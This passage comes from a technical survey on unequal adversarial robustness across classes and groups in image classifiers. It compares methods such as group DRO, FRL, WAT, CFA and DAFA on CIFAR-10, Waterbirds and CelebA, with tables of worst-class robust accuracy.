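| Larger class error under attack | 4.8% / 12.2% | 25.2% / 25.2% | 25.2% |

The attack moves an input by a full standard deviation in the easy class but by only half of one in the hard class. Shifting the boundary toward the hard class therefore prevents more errors than it causes. Adversarial training makes this shift, which lowers the average error by 2.3 points and raises the hard class's error by 10.

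In this example, the gap between the classes comes from minimizing the average error, and minimizing the larger of the two class errors removes it. The gap is not overfitting, because the example assumes unlimited data. Group weights also keep their effect because the classes overlap, so no boundary can fit every example.

*DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) argues that a class's robust accuracy depends more on its similarity to other classes than on its variance. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, a class's robust accuracy rose with its average distance from the other classes but was unrelated to its variance. In networks trained on cats and four other classes, cats were the hardest class when the other four were animals and the easiest when they were not.

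An experiment in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) fits this account. Removing cars, frogs, ships and trucks from CIFAR-10, which left most of the animals that resemble cats, raised worst-class robust accuracy only from 18.8% to 19.5%. Removing birds, cats, deer and dogs raised it to 50.7%, partly because the worst class was among those removed.

### Does worst-class robustness peak and then fall?

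The available measurements do not show whether the worst class's robust accuracy peaks before, after or at the same time as the average. Lee and colleagues report averages over the last five epochs, while Chiu and Ma report the best checkpoint. Wei and colleagues tracked average robust accuracy and the similarity between classes' features during training. If networks lose shared features late in training, similar classes, such as cats and dogs, might lose the most robustness. Testing this would require measuring each class's robust test accuracy throughout training.

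Average accuracy doesn't show how accuracy on the worst class changed during training. In the CIFAR-10 run of Wei and colleagues, the average fell by 5.3 points, a total of 53 points across the ten classes. The worst class may have lost much of that total or none of it.

Ahn's report comes closest to an answer, with training curves for individual CIFAR-100 classes. Training accuracy rose steadily for chairs but fluctuated for foxes, and robust test accuracy on foxes stayed below 5% at every training radius. Ahn concludes that robust overfitting in individual classes is the main obstacle to equal robustness. In the most striking example, a network had more than 80% robust training accuracy on foxes and 0% robust test accuracy. But that network was trained at a radius of 1/255 and tested at 8/255, so it could have failed without any overfitting. A large final gap between training and test accuracy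 also doesn't show that test accuracy was ever higher.

Curves of worst-class accuracy are also noisier than curves of average accuracy. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so a worst-class accuracy of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 for the average. Lee and colleagues therefore averaged over 15 networks, five from each of three runs.

### Group weights on attacked images

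Chiu and Ma tested adversarial group DRO, their combination of the two objectives, with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as groups and with the usual four groups on Waterbirds and CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy under attack at a radius of 2/255:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.7% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Group DRO | 53.6% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 55.5% | 37.7% |
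| Adversarial group DRO | 79.2% | 64.5% | 83.8% |

On CelebA, neither adversarial training nor group DRO could replace the other. Adversarial training alone reached 95.1% average accuracy under attack but only 37.7% in the worst group. Group DRO alone gave almost no protection against attacks. Combining the two raised worst-group accuracy by 46 points over adversarial training alone and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points.

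The algorithm also multiplies each step of the attack by the group's current weight. With ten equally weighted classes, each of the five steps is 0.001 instead of 0.01, so the attack can change a color value by about 0.005, less than the allowed 0.0078. Classes with low weights thus train against weaker attacks. A version with equally strong attacks on all groups still reached 83.3% on CelebA and 60.8% on Waterbirds, so scaling the attacks matters less than weighting the loss.

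Some of the figures are hard to interpret. On Waterbirds, the adversarially trained network's average accuracy under attack is 38.3%, lower than the 55.5% for its worst group. An average can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy, so the two figures can't come from the same attack on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial group DRO raised worst-class accuracy under attack from 51.4% to 61.3%. However, the attack was probably weak, because the averages of 77.7% to 79.2% are higher than the best results under AutoAttack with hundreds of millions of extra images.

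Chiu and Ma chose every network by its worst-group performance on validation data, so their gains already include the effect of early stopping. The results don't show whether group weights on attacked images would still help after full training.

### Separate weights and radii for each class

Xu and colleagues developed fair robust learning (FRL), which starts from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures each class's error on 300 validation images. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, FRL raises that class's loss weight, its attack radius or both. With a tolerance of 5 points, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 17.3% to 26.7% with larger weights and to 24.5% with larger radii. Using both raised it to 30.5% and raised average robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.3%.

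Larger weights mainly helped the network recognize unattacked images of the worst class. When Xu and colleagues increased only the weight on deer images' vulnerability to attack, deer images became harder to attack, but the network misclassified more of the unattacked ones. A larger radius for deer avoided this tradeoff.

Three later methods train with class-specific settings:

- **Worst-class adversarial training (WAT)** increases the loss weights of classes that do badly on validation data, using Hedge, an algorithm with exponential updates like those of group DRO.
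- **Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA)** adjusts each class's attack radius and regularization during training, and uses a modified weight average.
- **Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA)** moves weight from easier classes to harder ones that resemble them.

DAFA starts with all class weights at 1 and adjusts them once, after 70 epochs. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the network assigns to class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$. For each pair in which class $i$ is harder than class $j$, DAFA adds $\lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j)$ to the weight of class $i$ and subtracts the same amount from that of class $j$, where $\lambda$ is a constant.

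Suppose the network gives cat images a 40% probability of being cats and 25% of being dogs, and gives dog images a 50% probability of being dogs. With $\lambda = 1$, the transfer from dogs to cats is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. This pair alone changes the cat weight to 1.125 and the dog weight to 0.875. DAFA also multiplies the attack radius by the weight, so the radius becomes 9/255 for cats and 7/255 for dogs. If the network gives cat images only a 2% probability of being ships, the ship weight falls very little.

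Lee and colleagues compared these methods with balance adversarial training (BAT), the method from *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*. They added each one to TRADES on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over the last five epochs:

| Method | Average accuracy without attack | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
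| FRL | 83.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| BAT | 87.2% | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| CFA | 79.8% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

DAFA raised accuracy on the worst class by 9.2 points and lowered average accuracy by less than one point. The improvement was smaller on harder datasets. On STL-10, which also has ten classes, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 7.7% to 10.7%. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, or one more correct image out of the 100 in the class.

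Lee and colleagues reached 28.1% worst-class robust accuracy using only DAFA's loss weights and 23.6% using only its radii. The linear theory might suggest the opposite, since weights lose their effect once a model fits its data, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack can permanently change the solution. The weights probably helped more because these networks had not fully fit their data. TRADES also penalizes unstable predictions, which can keep the weighted part of the loss above zero.

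### Choosing which checkpoints to average

An ordinary running average includes every checkpoint, even overfit ones. CFA adds a checkpoint to the average only if its worst-class robust accuracy on validation data is above a threshold. With a threshold of 20%, a checkpoint that scores 24% on its worst class would enter the average, but one that scores 14% would not.

In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.3% for TRADES without averaging, 23.2% with an ordinary running average, and 27.6% with CFA's version of the average. Averaging alone therefore seems to help the worst class little, and selecting which checkpoints to average may help more. CFA's class-specific radii could explain part of its advantage over TRADES.

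Selecting checkpoints only helps if some are much better than others. CFA barely changed worst-class robust accuracy on STL-10 or CIFAR-100, where the worst class did badly throughout the last five epochs.

The same rule would be easy to add to group DRO. On CelebA, where worst-group accuracy collapses during training, a threshold of 80% would keep the final networks out of the average. The rule would then work largely as early stopping does, and would also need validation data with group labels.

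### Recent methods

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) limits how far the class weights can move from equality. If $\ell_c$ is the loss on attacked images of class $c$, its weights solve

$$\max_{w} \sum_{c} w_c\, \ell_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(U, w) \le \tau$$

where $U$ gives every class the same weight, $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and all weights are nonnegative and sum to one. With $\tau = 0$ this is ordinary adversarial training on balanced classes. As $\tau$ grows, it approaches adversarial group DRO, which can put all the weight on one class. To set the weights, the method uses a loss based on margins, because cross-entropy is a poor measure of the differences between classes.

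*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) criticizes FRL, CFA and WAT for choosing class weights by rules of thumb, separately from training the network, and proposes optimizing the weights and the network together. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) instead uses softened labels from a teacher network, which is promising because distillation also reduces robust overfitting. *GF-Score* (2026) measures how much robustness differs between a trained network's classes, without running attacks or changing training. This would help developers who currently track only average robustness.

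### Hard classes and rare groups

Results on CIFAR-10 classes are only indirect evidence about worst-group collapse. Cats make up 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. A network trained on Waterbirds can rely on the background and memorize the few exceptions. Memorizing 5,000 cats is much harder, and no single misleading feature causes most errors on them. Methods that improve results on cats may therefore work by moving a boundary between similar classes, as in the example with two bell curves, without preventing memorization.

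The distinction is not absolute. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* attributes part of its method's benefit to weaker spurious correlations. One of its test images shows a bird against a blue background like those behind planes in the training set. But CIFAR-10 has no labels for backgrounds, so it is hard to measure how many errors they cause.

CelebA would allow a better test because it has a rare group and a spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy on it is known to collapse under group DRO. An experimenter could run adversarial group DRO on CelebA for 50 epochs with weak regularization and record average and worst-group robust accuracy after each epoch.
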